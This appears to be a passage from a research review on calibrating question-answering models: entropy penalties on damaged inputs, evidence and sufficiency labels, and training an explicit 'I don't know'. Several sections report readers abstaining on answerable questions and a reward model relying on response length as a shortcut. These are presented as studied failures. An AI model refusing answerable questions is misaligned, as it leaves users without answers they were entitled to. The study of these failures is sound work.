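The models beat people on every kind of damaged input, but the comparison favours the models because they always had to choose a span, while people could leave an answer blank. Some of the damaged inputs are also still answerable. People scored 53.2 when the sentences were shuffled, presumably because a single sentence often contains everything needed to answer a SQuAD question. Training a model towards maximum entropy is wrong when the passage still supports the answer.

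### What the penalty changed on SQuAD

The models process at most 384 tokens at a time. A uniform distribution over 384 start positions has an entropy of log 384, about 5.95, and the end positions add the same amount, so the highest possible entropy is 11.9. BERT's entropy on inputs with function words removed rose from 3.43 before the penalty to 11.9 after training on that type of damage. Seven of the eight combinations of model and damage type reached 11.9 after such training.

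Confidence on undamaged questions barely changed. BERT's entropy on them was 1.38 without the penalty and 1.37 to 1.43 with it, and its F1 stayed at about 88. This is evidence against Lee and colleagues' concern that a plain penalty also lowers confidence in supported answers. The evidence is limited, though, because scrambled text is easy to tell from ordinary text, while a passage missing one fact looks much like the complete version.

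The exception was BERT with shuffled sentences, where entropy rose only from 1.43 to 1.48. BERT's scores on ordinary and shuffled passages rose and fell together as the penalty weight varied, so tuning selected the smallest weight, 0.01. Shinoda and colleagues infer that BERT cannot distinguish the two kinds of passage, and suggest this may be because its pretraining included predicting whether one sentence follows another. RoBERTa's pretraining omits that task, and its entropy reached the maximum.

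The models often still ranked the right answer first when their entropy was near its maximum. With all four penalties, RoBERTa's entropy on shuffled passages was about 11.9, yet it scored an F1 of 34.8 on them because the small remaining differences between its probabilities often favoured the correct span.

Training on one kind of damage often did little to lower confidence on another. After training on deleted questions, BERT's entropy on inputs without function words was 3.69, compared with 3.43 without the penalty, and RoBERTa's fell slightly, from 3.17 to 2.94. Training on missing function words did carry over to shuffled words, where BERT's entropy rose from 3.53 to 10.48. Both kinds of damage break grammar, so a model could detect them by similar signs. This pattern is more consistent with models learning to recognise particular kinds of damage than with models learning to check whether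 an answer has support. Penalising confidence on all four kinds at once worked for all four, except that BERT had trouble with sentence order, but the researchers did not test those models on a fifth kind.

### What it did on other datasets

The models then answered questions from five datasets they had not trained on. RoBERTa's F1 scores were:

| Penalty applied to | Natural Questions | SearchQA | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
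|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.8 | 30.7 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| Shuffled words | 57.0 | 23.6 | 66.7 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Shuffled sentences | 17.5 | 28.6 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| All four | 25.3 | 14.4 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 60.6 |

No penalty produced a clear gain for either model. The largest improvement was 0.8 points, for RoBERTa on SearchQA after training on deleted questions, but scores without any penalty varied by more than that between seeds. BERT's scores fell less than RoBERTa's, and its largest drop was 2.9 points, on Natural Questions. On two adversarial tests, which add a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages, no penalty changed either model's score by more than 1.2 points.

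RoBERTa's fall from 61.8 to 17.5 on Natural Questions is far too large to be chance, since the standard deviation across seeds was 3.9 points. The paper doesn't explain why performance suffered on this dataset but not on HotpotQA or NewsQA. The same model scored 17.0 on SQuAD passages with shuffled sentences, almost exactly its score on Natural Questions, so it may have been treating ordinary passages with an unfamiliar layout as if they were shuffled. If so, the penalty generalised to passages that do contain an answer. Entropies for the other datasets would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

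RoBERTa scored 91.3 on held-out SQuAD questions when trained with the sentence-shuffling penalty and 91.2 without it, so the damage was not visible on SQuAD. A developer who tuned the penalty on that dataset alone would have kept it.

### Is overconfidence the cause?

Feng and colleagues attributed the high scores that models give nonsensical inputs to the models' poor estimates of their own uncertainty. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) tested this in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* by applying input reduction to two pretrained language models, BERT and XLNet. Other researchers had found pretrained models to be better calibrated than older ones, so if poor calibration were the cause, the reduced questions should have become longer and more sensible. But BERT's reduced SQuAD questions still averaged only 2.3 words, and 40% were empty. In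 85% of cases, BERT was more confident in its answer to the reduced question than in its answer to the full one.

The fragments don't seem to exploit the quirks of one dataset either. Longpre and colleagues tested models on fragments produced by a model trained on a different dataset. On average, these fragments closed 46.6% of the gap between the models' F1 on randomly shortened questions and on full ones. The fragments also depended little on chance in training. Copies of a model trained with different random seeds produced fragments with an average overlap of 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random cuts.

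Some fragments may therefore contain useful information even though people don't recognise them as questions. In one example, the question "What's the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema?" is reduced to "news", and the model's confidence falls only from 0.57 to 0.51. The passage describes a cinema named the Classic as the country's last surviving news cinema, so "news" is quite a good search term for it despite being meaningless as a question.

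The researchers then penalised confidence on the fragments, using six training sets and testing on twelve datasets from other sources. F1 on those twelve fell by 2.7 points on average (95% confidence interval ±1.1), while F1 on the model's own dataset fell by 0.2. Adversarial scores fell by 0.6 points on average, but rose by 3.1 for models trained on SQuAD and by 1.0 for those trained on HotpotQA. The SQuAD gain is the best evidence in either paper that the penalty can improve robustness, but Shinoda and colleagues, who penalised different inputs, did not find a similar gain.

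The penalty did make BERT's reduced SQuAD questions easier to understand. People's F1 on them rose from 41.6 to 60.7, much as Feng and colleagues had found with an older model. A model's reduced questions can therefore make more sense to people while its answers on other datasets get slightly worse.

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, separated a model's calibration from its response to nonsense more directly. They studied fact verification, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to tell. They shortened the claim and left the evidence whole. When they cut one refuted claim about immunosuppression and the risk of severe respiratory illness to "is associated", the model still chose "refuted", with 0.904 confidence.

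Applying the entropy penalty to ordinary claims, with no reduced claims in training, improved calibration. On CovidFact, a set of claims about COVID-19, it cut the expected calibration error from 15.2% to 7.3%. But the average length of a reduced claim fell from 5.8 tokens to 4.7, so the better-calibrated model accepted even shorter fragments. Reduced claims also remained short on two other datasets, FEVER and VitaminC. On these, the models were slightly underconfident in the highest confidence band, which contained most of their predictions.

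When Kruengkrai and Yamagishi applied the penalty to the reduced claims instead, those claims improved but calibration hardly changed. Reduced CovidFact claims grew to 6.2 tokens, and the share of correct predictions whose reduced claim kept the most important word rose from 49.5% to 60.1%. Calibration error on CovidFact was 13.5%, much worse than with the penalty on ordinary claims and only a little better than with no penalty. On the other two datasets, it was within 0.3 points of the error with no penalty. A developer who wants both better calibration and reduced claims that keep the important words therefore can't rely on one version of the penalty.

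These results rule out general overconfidence as the whole explanation, but part of the original theory may still hold. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary inputs could still fail on nonsensical ones because, as Feng and colleagues argued, its training never included any.

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi offer another reason, that the fragments contain valid statistical patterns. They trained and tested new models on reduced claims only. Accuracy was 81.4% on CovidFact and 94.1% on FEVER, compared with 82.7% and 96.2% for models trained and tested on full claims. With the same number of random tokens, it was 74.8% and 79.4%. The fragments are therefore informative, but some of the information may come from how they were made. The first model had access to the whole claim when it selected the words to keep, so both the words and their number could reveal its verdict. On CovidFact, supported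 claims kept 11.9 tokens on average and refuted ones only 3.1. Length alone can't explain the whole result, though, because the random claims had the same lengths and gave lower accuracy.

### Scrambled text and missing facts

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that their penalty failed because the damaged inputs were unnatural. They draw on *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), which examines what happens when researchers delete words to find out which ones matter to a model. The shortened input is often unlike anything in the training data, so the model has not learned how to respond to it. Its confidence then partly reflects chance factors such as the random initial weights.

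Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To test how much a word matters, a researcher replaces it with a special mask token. The model never saw that token while training on this task, so its response can't reflect anything the training taught it about positive and negative words. To fix this, they also train the model on inputs with most of the words removed, keeping the original labels. An entropy penalty instead trains the model to be less confident on similar inputs.

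For question answering, the argument is that training a model to be unsure about scrambled text doesn't help, because real passages are never scrambled. But removing a supporting fact leaves ordinary English, as in the Korea passage, so the model can't detect the missing date from the grammar and has to compare the passage with the question. The negative results might therefore not apply to the evidence-negative texts of Lee and colleagues, whose gains on HotpotQA at least suggest that training on such texts helps.

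This reply is plausible, but the results for sentence shuffling count against it. Of the four kinds of damage, shuffling comes closest to natural text, since only the order of the sentences is odd, yet it did the most harm to RoBERTa on Natural Questions. One could answer that shuffled passages often still contain the evidence, so the penalty trained the model to give low confidence to answers it should have accepted. If so, the damaged inputs need to be truly unanswerable, not just natural.

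Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) provide better support in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. They removed whole sentences or optional phrases from the evidence for a claim, following rules that kept the remaining text grammatical, and human annotators judged whether the rest was still sufficient. Models often failed to recognise that evidence was missing. They were right only 21% of the time when the missing piece was an adverbial modifier and 63% of the time when it was part of a date.

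Atanasova and colleagues then trained models to distinguish complete evidence from versions with important information removed, using three models' agreement to label the new examples. F1 rose by up to 17.8 points on judging sufficiency and by up to 2.6 on the standard fact-checking tests. Training on fluent text with a missing fact can therefore improve a model's performance on its main task. But they used a contrastive objective, which trains a model to treat the two versions differently, and did not train the model towards a uniform distribution. Their model could also answer "not enough information". The fact-checking gains were measured on the test sets of the datasets used for training, so they don't show that the benefit extends to unfamiliar sources.

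### The penalty with the evidence removed

The closest test of the penalty itself uses images. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained models to answer questions about pictures whose important regions were known. One of their objectives removes those regions and penalises the divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's answer distribution. The penalty of Lee and colleagues has the same uniform target but measures the divergence in the opposite direction.

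On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, the penalty cut average confidence on images without the important regions from 55.2% to 4.2%. But accuracy on questions with a different mix of answers from the training data rose only from 36.8% to 38.3%, and the margin of error on the 36.8% figure alone is a percentage point. Accuracy on questions with the same mix as the training data stayed at about 71%.

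The penalty also had a serious side effect. When the model was given only the important regions, its accuracy fell from 48.8% to 10.8%, even though these regions contained all the evidence the question needed. Ying and colleagues fill each removed region with an artificial vector of minus ones, so the model could satisfy the penalty by giving up whenever the input contained many of these vectors. A text model could do the same with any regular trace of evidence removal, such as an unusually short passage.

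Training on images with only the important regions prevented this collapse. The experiment also tested these images without the penalty, a comparison that Lee and colleagues left out. The images alone raised accuracy on the unfamiliar mix of answers from 36.8% to 40.9%, and adding the penalty raised it to 41.5%, so most of the gain came from showing the model sufficient evidence. If the same holds for text, the evidence-positive passages probably account for most of the improvement on HotpotQA too.

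Low confidence on uninformative images also did not predict which models would generalise. Across a large set of models, its correlation with accuracy on the unfamiliar mix was 0.02, compared with 0.86 for accuracy on the familiar mix.

### Overshooting with natural text

Some studies apply entropy training to ordinary questions, so unnatural inputs can't explain every failure of the method. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to calibrate chatbots, which tend to become overconfident when developers train them on human preferences. They warn that maximising entropy alone "could overshoot" the point at which confidence matches accuracy.

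One of their models, a version of Mistral-7B, answered 59.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Its calibration error of 0.335 implies an average confidence of about 0.93, if nearly all of that error is overconfidence. With four options, maximum entropy means a confidence of 0.25. Training that raises entropy therefore moves the model's confidence from 0.93 towards 0.25, passing the right value of about 0.60 on the way. Entropy is calculated without the correct answers, so it can't be used to determine where to stop.

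Jin and colleagues use two linked levels of training. The upper level adjusts a scale and an offset for each token to raise entropy on held-out questions. The lower level keeps the model fitted to its training answers under those settings. They compared this method with a fixed-weight penalty, training on general instructions and testing on multiple-choice questions. The fixed penalty reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 44.2% and its calibration error from 0.335 to 0.210. With the two-level method, accuracy fell to 51.6% and calibration error to 0.082.

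These figures don't directly confirm the warning about overshooting, which is part of the motivation for the work, because calibration error doesn't show whether the penalised model was still overconfident or had become underconfident. The fixed penalty reduced the three other models' accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, and Mistral's results varied noticeably between runs. Some of Mistral's loss may also come from the extra training, since a different calibration method reduced its accuracy to 49.3%. Still, a fixed penalty on natural questions failed to protect accuracy on an unfamiliar test, as it had with RoBERTa. The penalty here applied to all held-out questions, answerable or not, so the result is more a warning about the penalty than a test of using it when evidence is missing.

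### The missing experiment

Neither Shinoda and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues ran the experiment that would decide whether the unnatural-input reply is correct. That experiment would mean training a reader with the plain penalty on fluent passages that lack one necessary fact, then testing it on multi-hop questions from other datasets. Lee and colleagues had suitable passages, but their original and challenge sets both come from HotpotQA. The two sets therefore share question writers, format and source material, so the challenge set is a weak test of generalisation.

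The experiment needs at least three comparison models. The first would train on the same complete passages without the penalty, to separate the effect of the passages from that of the penalty. The second would receive the penalty on scrambled passages, to isolate the effect of natural text. The third would receive it on passages missing an irrelevant sentence, to test whether the model only learns to detect that a sentence has been removed. People would need to check that the removed fact was necessary, as they did for the fact-checking evidence. Each model would need several random seeds, because the expected differences are only a few points.

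If the reply is right, the model penalised for confidence when facts are missing should beat all three others on the new datasets. The image results suggest it would beat the model trained only on complete passages by less than a point, and the experiments with question fragments suggest it would do slightly worse than that model.

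## The case for supervised evidence labels

An entropy penalty trains a model to be uncertain on some texts without showing it why. The model may learn to check for missing facts, but it may also learn to look for scrambled grammar or unusually short passages. With supervised labels, the developer supplies the reason directly. Evidence labels mark the sentences or paragraphs that support an answer, and sufficiency labels record whether the whole text contains enough information to answer the question.

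Trivedi and colleagues (2020) make the main argument for sufficiency labels in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* In one example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One paragraph gives 1947 as the year the Cold War started, and another gives it as the year India became independent. A good model uses the date in the first paragraph to find the country in the second. A poor model can look separately for any country that gained independence and any mention of the Cold War starting. It finds both paragraphs and answers "India" without comparing the dates. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning.

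### Splitting the supporting facts

The probe for disconnected reasoning runs a model twice on each question and never shows it all the supporting facts at once. HotpotQA supplies ten paragraphs per question, so one run omits the Cold War paragraph and the other omits the India paragraph. The probe keeps the more confident answer. If the model answers "India" with a confidence of 0.9 in the first run and names another country with a confidence of 0.4 in the second, the combined answer is "India", which is correct even though neither run's paragraphs justified it. When the task is to find the supporting paragraphs, the probe pools those found in the two runs.

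A question with *n* supporting facts has $2^{n-1}-1$ possible splits, so three facts give three splits. If the combined output is right for any split, the probe counts the question as answerable by disconnected reasoning. For each question, the researchers take the lower of the model's score on the full text and its score on the probe. The average of these lower scores is the part of the model's performance that disconnected reasoning can explain, and the researchers attribute the rest to reasoning over several facts.

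By this measure, early progress on HotpotQA looks much smaller. XLNet scored 14 F1 points more than an older recurrent network on a metric that combines the answer with the supporting paragraphs, but the part credited to multi-fact reasoning rose by only 3 points. On answers alone, XLNet's F1 was 71.9, with 17.5 points credited to multi-fact reasoning. As a check, the researchers built a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect facts across paragraphs. As expected, it scored almost the same on the probe as on the full task.

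The probe may be too harsh on XLNet, because a model that can answer from half the evidence doesn't necessarily ignore the other half when given both. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe penalises a model for filling in a missing fact from memory, even if it connects the facts correctly.

Evidence labels don't solve the problem on their own. XLNet, trained on the split texts, identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7, even though no single input contained all the evidence. A model can therefore learn to mark the right sentences individually without learning whether they fit together.

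### One complete text and two incomplete ones

To make the connection matter, Trivedi and colleagues turn each question with two supporting paragraphs into a group of three inputs. For the India question these are:

- a text with both supporting paragraphs and seven others, labelled sufficient
- a text with the India paragraph but not the Cold War one, labelled insufficient
- a text with the Cold War paragraph but not the India one, labelled insufficient

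The researchers drop one irrelevant paragraph from the complete text, so all three texts have nine paragraphs and a model can't identify the incomplete ones by counting paragraphs. Counting would have worked on some of Lee and colleagues' shortened passages.

If a model gets any of the three sufficiency labels wrong, it scores zero for the whole group. Otherwise it gets its ordinary score on the complete text. With the Cold War paragraph missing, a poor model still finds the India paragraph and adds the next best match, about a war that began in 1950. It labels the text sufficient and scores zero, even if it answered "India" correctly from the complete text. A good model would detect that 1950 doesn't match 1947. A model that gives every text the same label also scores zero.

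The transformed version of HotpotQA, which also requires the model to judge whether the context is sufficient, is harder to answer through disconnected reasoning. The researchers trained XLNet on texts with the supporting facts split up, so that it would learn to exploit shortcuts as fully as possible. Its answer F1 was 59.8 on the original dataset and 40.7 on the transformed one. This 19-point drop reflects the change in the test and does not show that training a reader with sufficiency labels makes it rely less on shortcuts.

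Showing that would mean running the probe on the same kind of model before and after a change in training. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) does this and reports less disconnected reasoning than in a BERT baseline, but it uses a causal training method rather than sufficiency labels. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests evidence labels more directly. It trains a model to predict the answer along with the supporting sentences and the links between people, places and things. The extra tasks could improve the model's answers on two multi-hop datasets, and they helped prevent shortcuts on four datasets built to remove them. This supports the position better than the 40.7 figure does, because it concerns what the model learned.

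### Letting the model choose the evidence

Lee and colleagues want the benefit of evidence labels without paying people to mark sentences. Their confidence penalty and QA results depend partly on evidence-positive texts, which a component called the interpreter assembles from the model's own confidence. It starts with the sentence that contains the answer and adds one sentence at a time. If *D* is the full passage, *E* the set chosen so far and *s* a candidate sentence, the score of *s* for question *Q* and answer *A* is

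$$P(A \mid Q, E \cup s) - P(A \mid Q, E) + P(A \mid Q, D) - P(A \mid Q, D \setminus (E \cup s)).$$

The first difference is the rise in confidence when *s* is added to the chosen set. The second is the fall in confidence when *s* and the chosen set are removed from the passage. The interpreter keeps adding the sentence with the highest score until it has five sentences or the best score is negative.

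The removal part always removes the answer sentence, because the chosen set always includes it. A span reader can't mark an answer that is no longer in the text, so this part can only distinguish between candidates when the answer also appears elsewhere in the passage. Lee and colleagues don't discuss this, but adding the removal part did improve the selections considerably.

On HotpotQA's training data, 61.13% of the sentences the interpreter selected were ones people had marked (precision), and it selected 86.64% of all the marked sentences (recall). Selecting every sentence in the two relevant paragraphs would give perfect recall but only 36.94% precision.

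The interpreter's recall was 87%. People marked 2.38 sentences per question on average, so it missed about 0.32 sentences per question. If no text missed more than one, roughly a third of the supposedly evidence-positive texts lacked a sentence that people considered necessary. Training then rewards the model for being confident on these incomplete texts, when its confidence should be lower.

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing evidence. AIR is an existing retrieval method that needs no labels either.

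| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 63.06 | 69.57 | 66.16 |
| Insertion only, without removal | 53.56 | 62.38 | 54.05 |
| Interpreter on the single-paragraph baseline | 57.50 | 63.71 | 56.76 |
| Interpreter on the model with the plain penalty | 62.04 | 87.10 | 70.30 |
| Interpreter on the full model | 61.09 | 86.59 | 69.35 |

The method is circular, because a model that may be taking shortcuts chooses the evidence that is supposed to correct it. Suppose a model gives "Korea" a probability of 0.85 only because it is a country. The probability stays at 0.85 whether the interpreter adds "World War II ended in 1945" or a sentence about Korean exports, so it doesn't show which sentence matters. The table supports this: the baseline that relied on shortcuts scored 12.6 F1 points lower than the full model at choosing evidence. Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by training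 with the penalty first and then extracting evidence. The plain penalty was slightly better than the biased predictor at choosing evidence, although it gave worse answers.

The interpreter also replaces only some of the evidence labels. It needs no marked sentences, but the method still uses HotpotQA's record of which two paragraphs are relevant. Trivedi and colleagues need only that record to generate every sufficiency label.

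### A reader that sees only its chosen sentences

Even with human labels, a model can mark the right sentences but base its answer on something else. Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension*, prevent this with two modules. The first extracts sentences from the passage. The second receives only the question and those sentences, and outputs either an answer or "Can Not Answer". If it outputs "Can Not Answer", the extractor adds its next-ranked sentence and the second module runs again, up to a limit of five sentences.

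During joint training, the researchers sample a set of sentences from the extractor. If the set lacks any sentence that people marked as evidence, they change the correct output to "Can Not Answer". They also replace one relevant paragraph with a decoy that resembles the question. For the Korea question, the answer module would receive "Korea got independence in 1945" on its own and learn to reject it. Without this training, an answer module that reads only the extracted sentences could still guess the only country they mention.

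Nishida and colleagues compared this pipeline with a one-stage model that reads the whole passage and predicts the answer and the evidence together. They trained both models with the "Can Not Answer" label. When one marked sentence was missing, the pipeline correctly refused more often than the one-stage model (92.8% versus 80.0%). It also wrongly refused more often when nothing was missing (25.3% versus 13.3%).

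The pipeline classified questions as answerable or unanswerable more accurately than the one-stage model, 88.7% to 85.6%, but 72% of the test questions were unanswerable, which favours a cautious model. With equal numbers of each, the same error rates would put the one-stage model slightly ahead, at 86.0% to 84.5%. On the standard HotpotQA questions, which all have answers, the two models' F1 scores were 72.9 and 72.8, so the pipeline didn't improve the answers, though it does make it possible to check which sentences they came from.

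Supervising the choice of sentences can make a model easier to mislead. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested such two-stage models by adding distracting text to their inputs. Models trained on human evidence labels lost 4 to 10 points more accuracy than models that learned to choose sentences without them. Training on examples with added text, labeled to show what to ignore, improved robustness by up to 4.9%. The labels may therefore need to cover the kind of distracting text that will appear in use.

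### Rewarding quoted evidence

Large language models often answer from documents retrieved by a search system, which may miss the ones they need. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use evidence labels to train models for this setting. They collect passages for each question with five retrieval methods, then include the supporting passages in half of the training inputs and leave them out of the other half. Before answering, the model must either quote its evidence or state that the evidence is insufficient and that it is relying on its own knowledge.

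Training is by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The reward has stages:

- 0 for a response in the wrong format
- 0.5 for the right format with the wrong judgement about sufficiency
- 1.5 for correctly reporting insufficient evidence
- 1.5 plus a bonus for correctly judging the evidence sufficient, where the bonus depends on how closely the quotation and the answer match the references

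Under *GRACE*, when the date is removed from the Korea passage, a model that quotes the passage and answers "Korea" earns 0.5. If it discloses that the text doesn't establish the answer, it earns 1.5 and may still say "Korea", because the reward ignores answers from memory. This avoids a problem with the entropy penalty, which can penalize a large model for knowing when the war ended.

Zhao and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Another language model graded the responses to produce the percentages below, and the balanced column weights both kinds of question equally.

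| Dataset and training | Evidence present | Evidence missing | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, untrained | 89.5 | 60.8 | 75.2 |
| HotpotQA, imitation | 84.1 | 44.1 | 64.1 |
| HotpotQA, *GRACE* | 91.6 | 66.2 | 78.9 |
| QASPER, untrained | 78.8 | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| QASPER, imitation | 62.3 | 67.3 | 64.8 |
| QASPER, *GRACE* | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.6 |

The "imitation" models learned to copy model responses built from the same labels. This training made the Qwen model worse on HotpotQA, so how a developer uses the labels also matters. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model memorised answer templates, since the examples contained no reasoning. But with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, imitation beat *GRACE* on HotpotQA, 69.0 to 66.7. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once, on 500 HotpotQA questions, so gaps of two or three points don't mean much.

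In one variation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the graded bonus for evidence with one that required an exact match, which a quotation several sentences long will seldom achieve. The overlap between the quoted and the labelled evidence fell from 70.36 to 21.82, while correct answers to supported questions went from 91.6% to 92.6%. Without a usable reward for evidence, the model quoted much less of the right text. Anyone who wants to check answers against a source therefore needs that reward, though the reward doesn't seem to have improved the answers themselves.

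They also used HotpotQA to test a version trained on a different dataset, and describe it as still better than the untrained model. But averaged over three retrieval methods, its accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 78.4% for the untrained model with three examples in its prompt and 81.1% for the version trained on HotpotQA. On these results, learning to judge whether evidence is sufficient in one kind of text gave no clear benefit in another. Shinoda and colleagues found the same weakness in the entropy penalty.

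### Labels for legal answers

Few organisations have a labelled collection the size of HotpotQA for their own documents. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) start with only 100 questions, each with a supporting passage and a reference answer. Experts wrote the questions about a reference work on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The aim is to build a reward model, which scores other models' responses and can then guide their training.

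The researchers build six contexts for each question. Three contain the supporting passage and nine distractors, and the other three contain ten distractors and nothing from its topic. Four language models answer every question in every context, which gives 2,400 responses, and an AI judge labels each one. If the supporting passage is missing, a refusal ranks above any attempt to answer. If it is present, responses are ranked first by whether they attempt an answer, then by whether the context supports it, and then by whether it is correct and complete. This produces 1,220 pairs, each with a better and a worse response, and training raises the reward model's score for the better response relative to the worse one.

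Training on the legal pairs hardly helped at first. Ministral-8B, the strongest model they trained, picked the better response 59.3% of the time before training and 61.9% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers attribute this to response length. When the evidence was missing, the preferred refusals averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers 104, so the model could use length to choose between them instead of learning the judgement the labels were meant to teach. The researchers then rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the preferred answers in length and structure. Accuracy rose to 81.8%, and to 84.9% when they added general-purpose training pairs, 25.6 points above its accuracy before training.

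All these scores come from test pairs rewritten in the same way, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the rewriting. Still, the model learned little from the original pairs, even though they recorded the same preferences as the rewritten ones. A correct label can fail to teach the intended distinction if the example also contains an easier cue. Similarly, a question-answering model can train on correct answers without learning to read the passage.

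Whether to answer at all decided 957 of the 1,220 pairs, while whether the context supported the response decided only 169. The support labels were also the least reliable. Four AI judges agreed with one another on 84.3% of them, but chance alone would produce 74.7% agreement. The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a response had attempted an answer.

The training carried over to American law for one model but not much for others. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, Ministral-8B rose from 54.2% to 70.4%, while two Qwen models gained less than three points. Before training, Ministral-8B answered "yes" almost every time, so part of its gain came from reducing that bias toward "yes". On bar exam questions it gained 4.3 points, well within the margin of error for 117 questions. Franzone and colleagues haven't yet used the reward models to train a system that writes legal answers.

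### What labels cost and where they fail

Lee and colleagues call human evidence labels expensive but give no figure. The cost depends on what people have to mark. Once people have marked the supporting paragraphs, a program can remove them to produce sufficiency labels, as Trivedi and colleagues, *GRACE* and the legal study do. *GRACE* used 2,000 labelled HotpotQA questions, which its paper puts at a tenth of the annotation cost of earlier methods. But *GRACE* needs the exact supporting sentences for every training question, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't test it on datasets without them.

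Paragraph labels seem fairly accurate. After removing the evidence paragraphs, Trivedi and colleagues asked crowd workers about 115 of those that remained, and only two could replace a missing one. They judged HotpotQA's sentence labels "too noisy" to use in the same way. Nishida and colleagues found that some necessary sentences were unmarked and some unnecessary ones were marked. For a question about the sequel to a 1992 video game, annotators hadn't marked the sentence that identifies the sequel. For a question about the author of *The Stand*, they had marked a sentence about an actor's awards, which the answer doesn't depend on. A model trained strictly on these labels would learn to accept an incomplete text in the first case and reject a complete one in the second.

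No study of text appears to have trained the same model once with human evidence labels and once with a confidence penalty. Lee and colleagues could have made this comparison because HotpotQA has the labels, but they used the labels only to grade the interpreter. Ying and colleagues came closer in their image experiments, where training on only the important regions helped more than the penalty did. But a developer has to know which regions are important before removing them, so the penalty in that experiment needed the same labels.

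*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) raises a doubt about comparisons between evidence labels and a confidence penalty. It examined two methods that train a model to rely on the image regions people consider important. Accuracy improved by about as much when random numbers replaced the human judgements, even if the numbers changed on every pass through the data. The paper also tested a regulariser related to the confidence penalty, which needs no labels and pushes the model's answers towards zero. Better accuracy after training with evidence labels therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from the evidence, so a fair comparison with a penalty would also need a model trained on shuffled labels.

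## The case for training an explicit "I don't know"

A model trained with the confidence penalty might spread its probability evenly over every word of the Korea passage. A developer could then see that the model is unsure, but not why. The passage may lack the date the war ended, name several countries that fit the question equally well, or look unlike the training data. If the model has a "no answer" option that training reserves for missing evidence, choosing it indicates that the model is unsure because the passage lacks the answer.

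Supporters of an explicit "I don't know" train abstention as a separate response, with its own examples and often its own reward. The main risk is false refusal, in which the model abstains on a question it could have answered. The user then gets no answer, whereas a model trained only to lower its confidence on unanswerable inputs still gives the correct answer when it wrongly doubts it.

### Readers that abstain too easily

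SQuAD 2.0 made abstention a standard part of reading comprehension. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored an F1 of 85.8 on the older, fully answerable SQuAD. The same design, retrained for SQuAD 2.0, estimated the probability that each question had no answer and abstained above a tuned threshold. It scored 66.3 on the new test, while people scored 89.5 and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When the systems tested wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half the time they gave the tempting phrase that the question's writer had in mind.

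Language models later overtook people on these questions. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on unanswerable questions also made models harder to mislead. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on either the older SQuAD or SQuAD 2.0, then added a distracting sentence to the test passages. In one example, the question is about the body of water to the east, the correct answer is the Colorado River, and the added sentence names a different body of water "to the west".

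The distracting sentences lowered RoBERTa's F1 by 21.0 points after training on the older SQuAD and by 26.8 after training on SQuAD 2.0. However, the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 switched from a right answer to a wrong one on only 8.0% of the questions, compared with 24.5% for the model trained on the older SQuAD. On another 20.5%, it switched from a right answer to "unanswerable". BERT and SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 made that switch to "unanswerable" on 14.7% and 20.1% of the questions, respectively.

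The researchers then removed the "unanswerable" option and made the models choose a span. RoBERTa's F1 under attack was 75.1 with SQuAD 2.0 training and 70.5 without it, and the other two models also improved. Training on unanswerable questions had taught the models to reject the distracting answer, but they often abstained instead of returning to the right one.

A second attack suggests why. The researchers copied the question's wording into a false statement and put "not" before an adjective, as in "not independent". The readers then switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of all questions. They seem to use another shortcut, looking for the sentence that most resembles the question and abstaining if it contradicts the question, even when the answer is elsewhere in the passage.

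Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, tried to fix this with a new loss. The usual method, described earlier for *BERT*, treats "no answer" as a span at the front of the input. They object that an unanswerable question has no span at all. For an unanswerable input of *n* tokens with start scores $s_k$ and softmax probabilities $p_k$, their loss for the start position is

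$$L = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log\big(1-\sigma(s_k)\big),$$

where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns each score into a separate probability between 0 and 1. The loss for the end position has the same form. The first term is smallest when the probabilities are uniform, so it is a confidence penalty under another name. The second term pushes every score below zero. At test time the reader gives no answer if even its best span has a negative score.

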